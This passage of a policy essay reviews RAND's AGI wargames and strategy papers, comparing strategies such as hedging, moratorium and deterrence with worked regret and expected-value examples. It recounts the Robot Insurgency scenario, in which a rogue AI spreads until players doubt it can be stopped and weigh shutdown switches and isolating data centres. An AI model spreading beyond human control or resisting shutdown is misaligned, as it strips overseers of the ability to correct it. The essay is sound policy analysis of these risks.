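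Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. Players suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. All four groups also thought a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, would help against a rogue AI.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes how 119 participants responded to a scenario in which a virus is accidentally released and governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance, which would also help against a natural pandemic, so the case for it doesn't depend on AGI.

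The largest of the four studies, which Predd did not co-write, concerns the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, with Anton Shenk, Rich Girven and Gregory Smith, 2026) draws together 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. The players came from government, business and civil society, and in nearly every game they warned that AGI could rapidly displace entire categories of workers.

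Agreement across so many games is better evidence of what worries people than agreement across six, but it doesn't show how likely mass unemployment is, because the scenarios assumed that advanced AI would cause profound economic disruption.

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding of the center's research, that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The exercises support this less strongly than their number suggests, because analysts search the notes for missing capabilities and playbooks, and almost any difficult scenario will produce a list of them. A need that appears in different crises is more informative. Players in both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to analyse advanced AI quickly, which makes that capability a better investment than one suited to a single scenario.

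Robot Insurgency also shows where contingency planning may fail. Many players thought that once a rogue AI had spread as far as it does in the second turn, an effective response might be nearly impossible. If they are right, a plan that starts when the crisis starts would come too late, and the government would have to rely on prevention and on backup systems already in place. Some groups discussed building shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines, but they worried about security, civil rights and the difficulty of working with so many manufacturers.

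Even a good plan needs updating as the technology changes. The Robot Insurgency crisis is set in late 2025 or early 2026, and RAND told players to assume that technology and world politics would not have changed much by then. That date has passed, so officials would need to check any playbook from those exercises against the AI systems of December 2026 before relying on it.

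## How can a government choose a strategy without knowing how AI will develop?

A government can keep crisis plans for several futures, but its overall strategy is less flexible because it can't race to build more capable AI and halt development at the same time. Two RAND papers from 2026 deal with this choice. Predd is the lead author of one, which looks for aims that people on opposite sides could share. The other compares possible strategies and recommends spending money now to keep most of them available.

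### Aims that opponents could share

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, which Predd and colleagues published in March 2026, starts from a debate that has become polarised. Yuan Luming of Fudan University in Shanghai, who introduced a Chinese version of the paper, describes one camp that insists on rapid progress and another that sees AI as a threat to human existence.

Predd and colleagues argue that to realise the benefits of AI, humanity needs a human-AI ecosystem in which people keep meaningful agency, roughly a real ability to direct their own future. It also needs a global security architecture that keeps relations between rivals stable enough for them to build that ecosystem. Each depends on the other. Governments that fear a sudden attack are unlikely to spend years working out how to keep people in charge of AI, and a treaty would do little if its signatories no longer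 controlled the systems it covers.

Yuan says Predd and colleagues also find that the United States and China, despite their rivalry, share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed."

This agreement about goals leaves most of the disagreement about how to reach them unresolved. Someone who wants to speed up AI development could accept both conditions and argue that American leadership is the fastest way to a stable world. Someone who wants to stop development could also accept them, and point out that neither has been met yet. People who think nobody can coexist safely with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would reject the first condition.

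### Seven strategies and five uncertainties

RAND's other paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, treats coexistence as an open question. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in September 2026 without naming its authors or otherwise linking it to Predd, but the paper's ideas closely resemble those in *Finding Common Ground*.

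The paper sets out seven archetypal strategies. Three assume that people and advanced AI can coexist. Under Dominance, the United States leads development and suppresses everyone else's. Under Co-Development, it builds safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China, pooling computing power and sharing governance. Under Preparedness, a looser approach, companies make voluntary commitments, release systems in stages, accept independent testing and report incidents, while the country improves its ability to recover from accidents.

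Three more strategies aim to prevent dangerous AI or to survive it. A Moratorium is a verifiable worldwide halt to AI development above set thresholds. Under Deterrence, the United States would halt its most advanced AI work and use all its power to prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary. Continuity of Society is a last resort for when prevention has failed and coexistence looks impossible. The government would build scattered, self-sustaining settlements where some people might survive with control over their own lives.

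Supporters of acceleration believe that constraining AI is more dangerous than developing it. They expect markets, competition and rapid trial and error to make AI safe as it develops.

The strategy that looks best depends on five uncertainties. Clark's summary gives the direction each answer favors, and the table lists the strategies that suit each direction.

| Uncertainty | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
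| Will AI's risks soon outweigh its benefits? | Preparedness, Moratorium or Deterrence | Acceleration |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Dominance, Co-Development, Preparedness or Acceleration | Moratorium, Deterrence or Continuity of Society |
| Can countries cooperate to restrain AI? | Co-Development or Moratorium | Deterrence |
| Can one country gain and keep a decisive lead? | Dominance | Co-Development or Preparedness |
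| Can technology controls suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence or Dominance | Preparedness or Acceleration |

Most of the strategies depend on getting several answers right. If an official were 80% sure of each of the five answers, and the answers were independent, the chance of being right about all five would be about 33%.

Some mistakes would also be much worse than others. If the United States chose Deterrence and couldn't suppress foreign programmes, it would have stopped its own work while its rivals carried on. If it chose Dominance and coexistence with AGI proved impossible, it would have won a race to build a technology it could not survive. It is also unclear whether a lead would be an advantage. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* describes ways AGI might weaken Washington or Beijing as well as strengthen them.

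### Freedom of Action

RAND's recommendation is a strategy called Freedom of Action, which has four lines of effort:

1. Build a human-AI ecosystem, by investing in AI safety, protecting human agency, sharing the benefits and preparing society for disruption.
2. Build a security architecture, with tools to understand advanced AI at home and abroad, ways to verify international agreements, and regulators who know the technology.
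3. Overhaul the national security agencies so they can cope with AI and make use of it.
4. Help citizens, companies and governments respond, through better information, wider AI literacy, useful applications and emergency plans.

The first two nearly match the two conditions in *Finding Common Ground*. They create option value because the same tools serve several strategies. A reliable way to count another country's AI chips would help enforce a Moratorium, help partners in Co-Development trust each other, and help a government pursuing Deterrence identify targets.

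Freedom of Action keeps some options more open than others. A self-sustaining settlement would take years to build, and none of the four lines of effort would start one. The strategy also seeks both American geopolitical advantage and humanity's survival with its agency intact, and these goals could conflict. Co-Development might serve the second goal at the expense of the first, since the United States would share control with China.

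### How the choice depends on the decision rule

The example below shows when keeping options open is a good idea. It uses illustrative scores for three simplified strategies in two possible futures, where higher is better. A strategy's regret in a given future is how far its score falls below that of the best strategy for that future.

| Strategy | Score if danger is distant | Score if danger is near | Largest regret |
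|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Restrain | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Hedge | 85 | 45 | 15 |

An official who looks only at the worst case would choose restraint, whose lowest score is 50, compared with 45 for hedging and 0 for acceleration. But that official would give up 35 points in the distant future to gain 5 in the worst case.

An official who wants to keep regret small would hedge. Hedging falls 15 points short of the best choice in either future, while restraint could fall short by 50 and acceleration by 60.

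Someone willing to put a probability on the futures can compare average scores instead. If *p* is the probability that danger is distant, the expected scores are

Accelerate: 100*p*

Restrain: 50*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 10*p*

Hedge: 85*p* + 45(1 − *p*) = 45 + 40*p*

Hedging beats restraint when *p* is above 0.30 and beats acceleration when *p* is below 0.75, so it is the best choice only between those values.

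Under deep uncertainty nobody can agree on *p*, which makes the regret rule attractive. But the rule has a flaw, because its answer can depend on strategies that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a crash moratorium that scores 0 if danger is distant and 110 if it is near. Its largest regret is 100, so an official following the rule would reject it. Yet it raises the best possible score when danger is near from 60 to 110, so hedging's largest regret rises to 65 while restraint's stays at 50. Under the rule, the official should now switch from hedging to restraint. Adding an option never changes the order of the existing ones when they are ranked by expected score. A government that used the regret rule would need to be careful about which strategies it put on the list.

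### Objections to hedging

Clark expects keeping options open to cost the United States a lot of money. Clark thinks current American strategy looks mostly like Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a faster engine for a car and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. This is a fair argument for spending something on precautions, but Clark doesn't say how much.

The choice depends heavily on how expensive hedging is. If the expense lowered hedging's score by another 15 points in both futures, to 70 and 30, hedging would beat restraint only when *p* was above 0.60 and acceleration only when *p* was below 0.50, so it would never have the highest expected score. It would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 30. An official who followed the regret rule would keep hedging until the extra reduction reached 35 points, even though hedging would have stopped having the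 highest expected score well before then. The regret rule alone therefore can't justify an expensive programme.

The best reply is that some hedges bring enough benefit to justify their expense. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) explores scenarios in which AI accidents do different amounts of damage, and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive one. A country that recovers faster from accidents can keep using AI while others are repairing the damage. This argument is convincing for backup systems and cyberdefence, but less so for tools to verify a treaty that may never exist.

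Another objection is that people who are confident in their forecasts should act on them. In the example they should, since anyone who puts *p* above 0.75 does better on average by accelerating, and anyone who puts it below 0.30 does better by restraining. In *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three co-authors commit to one strategy in this way. They want humanity to delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also want countries to deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". They had earlier predicted that the current race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and if that is right, a hedge looks too cautious.

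But a government has to act for people whose forecasts conflict. In November 2026, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues would deliberately delay superintelligence until that same year. Just over a week before the debate, Croxton (2026) had reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

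If officials disagree about *p*, with one setting it at 0.9 and another at 0.2, for example, hedging can be a reasonable compromise even if it is nobody's first choice.

| Strategy | Expected score if *p* is 0.9 | Expected score if *p* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 90 | 20 |
| Restrain | 51 | 58 |
| Hedge | 81 | 53 |

By their own estimates, the optimist gives up 9 points by agreeing to hedge and the pessimist gives up 5. Each would lose almost 40 if the government chose the other's favourite strategy. This is probably the best argument for the kind of common ground Predd and colleagues are looking for, and neither official has to change their forecast to accept it.

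Confidence may also be the wrong test when a mistake would be irreversible. *The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) argues that leaders owe special duties to their own citizens but must also avoid grave harm to people of any nationality. Cibralic concludes that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies leaders may consider, and that leaders should weigh national interests only within those limits. If a score of 0 stands for such a catastrophe, acceleration is ruled out even for someone 90% sure that danger is distant. Hedging would then be the best remaining choice whenever *p* was above 0.30. But almost every strategy carries some risk of catastrophe, so it is hard to decide how high that risk must be to rule a strategy out.

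The objection about time is harder to answer, because an option is useful only if a government can still exercise it, and Predd accepts that time may be short. On the podcast The Trajectory, Predd advised leaders to assume that AGI will be transformational if it arrives, and warned that progress is outpacing the capacity to govern it.

Suppose a government has only an even chance of seeing danger early enough to use its hedge, and a hedge it can't use scores 0. Hedging's average score in the near future then falls from 45 to 22.5, and it is the best choice only when *p* is between about 0.52 and 0.60. Hedging does worse under the regret rule if the official counts "near, with no warning" as a separate future. It could then fall short of the best choice by 60, as much as acceleration could, so under that rule the official should restrain.

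The best answer is to start early and build things that work even if no warning comes. *Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI*, an essay on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page, similarly argues that nuclear strategists could adapt over many years, but the United States and its rivals may have to build a security architecture for AGI in advance. Early action helps only with measures that governments can finish in time. A government would also need to decide soon which options to fund, which makes the strategy less of a wait-and-see approach than its name suggests.

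Finally, preparations can alarm a rival. Tougher data centres protect a country against sabotage, but a rival might see them as preparation for a fight. An overhaul of the security agencies to exploit AI would look even more threatening. The example leaves out this risk because it assumes that the choice of strategy doesn't affect how near the danger is.

If *p* is 0.60, hedging has an expected score of 69, acceleration 60 and restraint 54. Hedging would score lower than acceleration only if it frightened rivals enough to push *p* below 0.375, assuming acceleration frightened no one and left *p* at 0.60. It would score lower than restraint only if it pushed *p* below 0.225, assuming restraint also left *p* at 0.60.

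A government can also choose preparations that reassure its rivals. Unlike a secret military programme, verification tools and shared incident reports give a rival more information about what the country is doing. The title of RAND's strategy doesn't help, because Chinese officials who read that the United States wants to "secure geopolitical advantage" may well assume that every measure in the plan serves that purpose.

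### Three other proposals

Some strategists think threats would work better than reassurance. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that great powers can already deter one another from a destabilising bid for superintelligence. If one country's project looked too dangerous, a rival could sabotage it by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They also propose limiting the spread of dangerous AI and strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces. Unlike RAND's Deterrence archetype, their plan doesn't require the United States to halt its development first.

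Their approach offers a way to stop a reckless rival that refuses to negotiate, but it depends on governments recognising a dangerous project in time and roughly agreeing on what counts as one. A country that mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance might start the war it was trying to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on the Geopolitics of AGI Substack, calls the proposal compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

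Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War nuclear rivalry, but their AGI Rideout strategy relies on making attacks less useful. If the American AI industry could lose several data centres and carry on, a rival would gain little by bombing them. The United States could then keep developing AI without sprinting for AGI or slowing down. This strategy is narrower than Freedom of Action and probably easier to carry out, since it needs no agreement with China. It offers less protection if a rival builds AGI first and gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because surviving an attack on its data centres wouldn't help a country that had already lost the race.

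Mazarr and Agachi survey existing AI strategies, compare six archetypes of their own, and identify "no-regret steps" that could be a more modest starting point for a fuller strategy. Read strictly, the phrase sets a higher standard than hedging does, since the hedge in the example has a regret of 15 in both futures. A no-regret step would have to be worth taking whichever strategy the government later chose. The ability to test advanced AI quickly, which players wanted in both Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, comes close to meeting that standard. Such steps are the easiest to defend to people who disagree about AGI, but they don't settle whether a government should slow down, which is the decision those people disagree about most.
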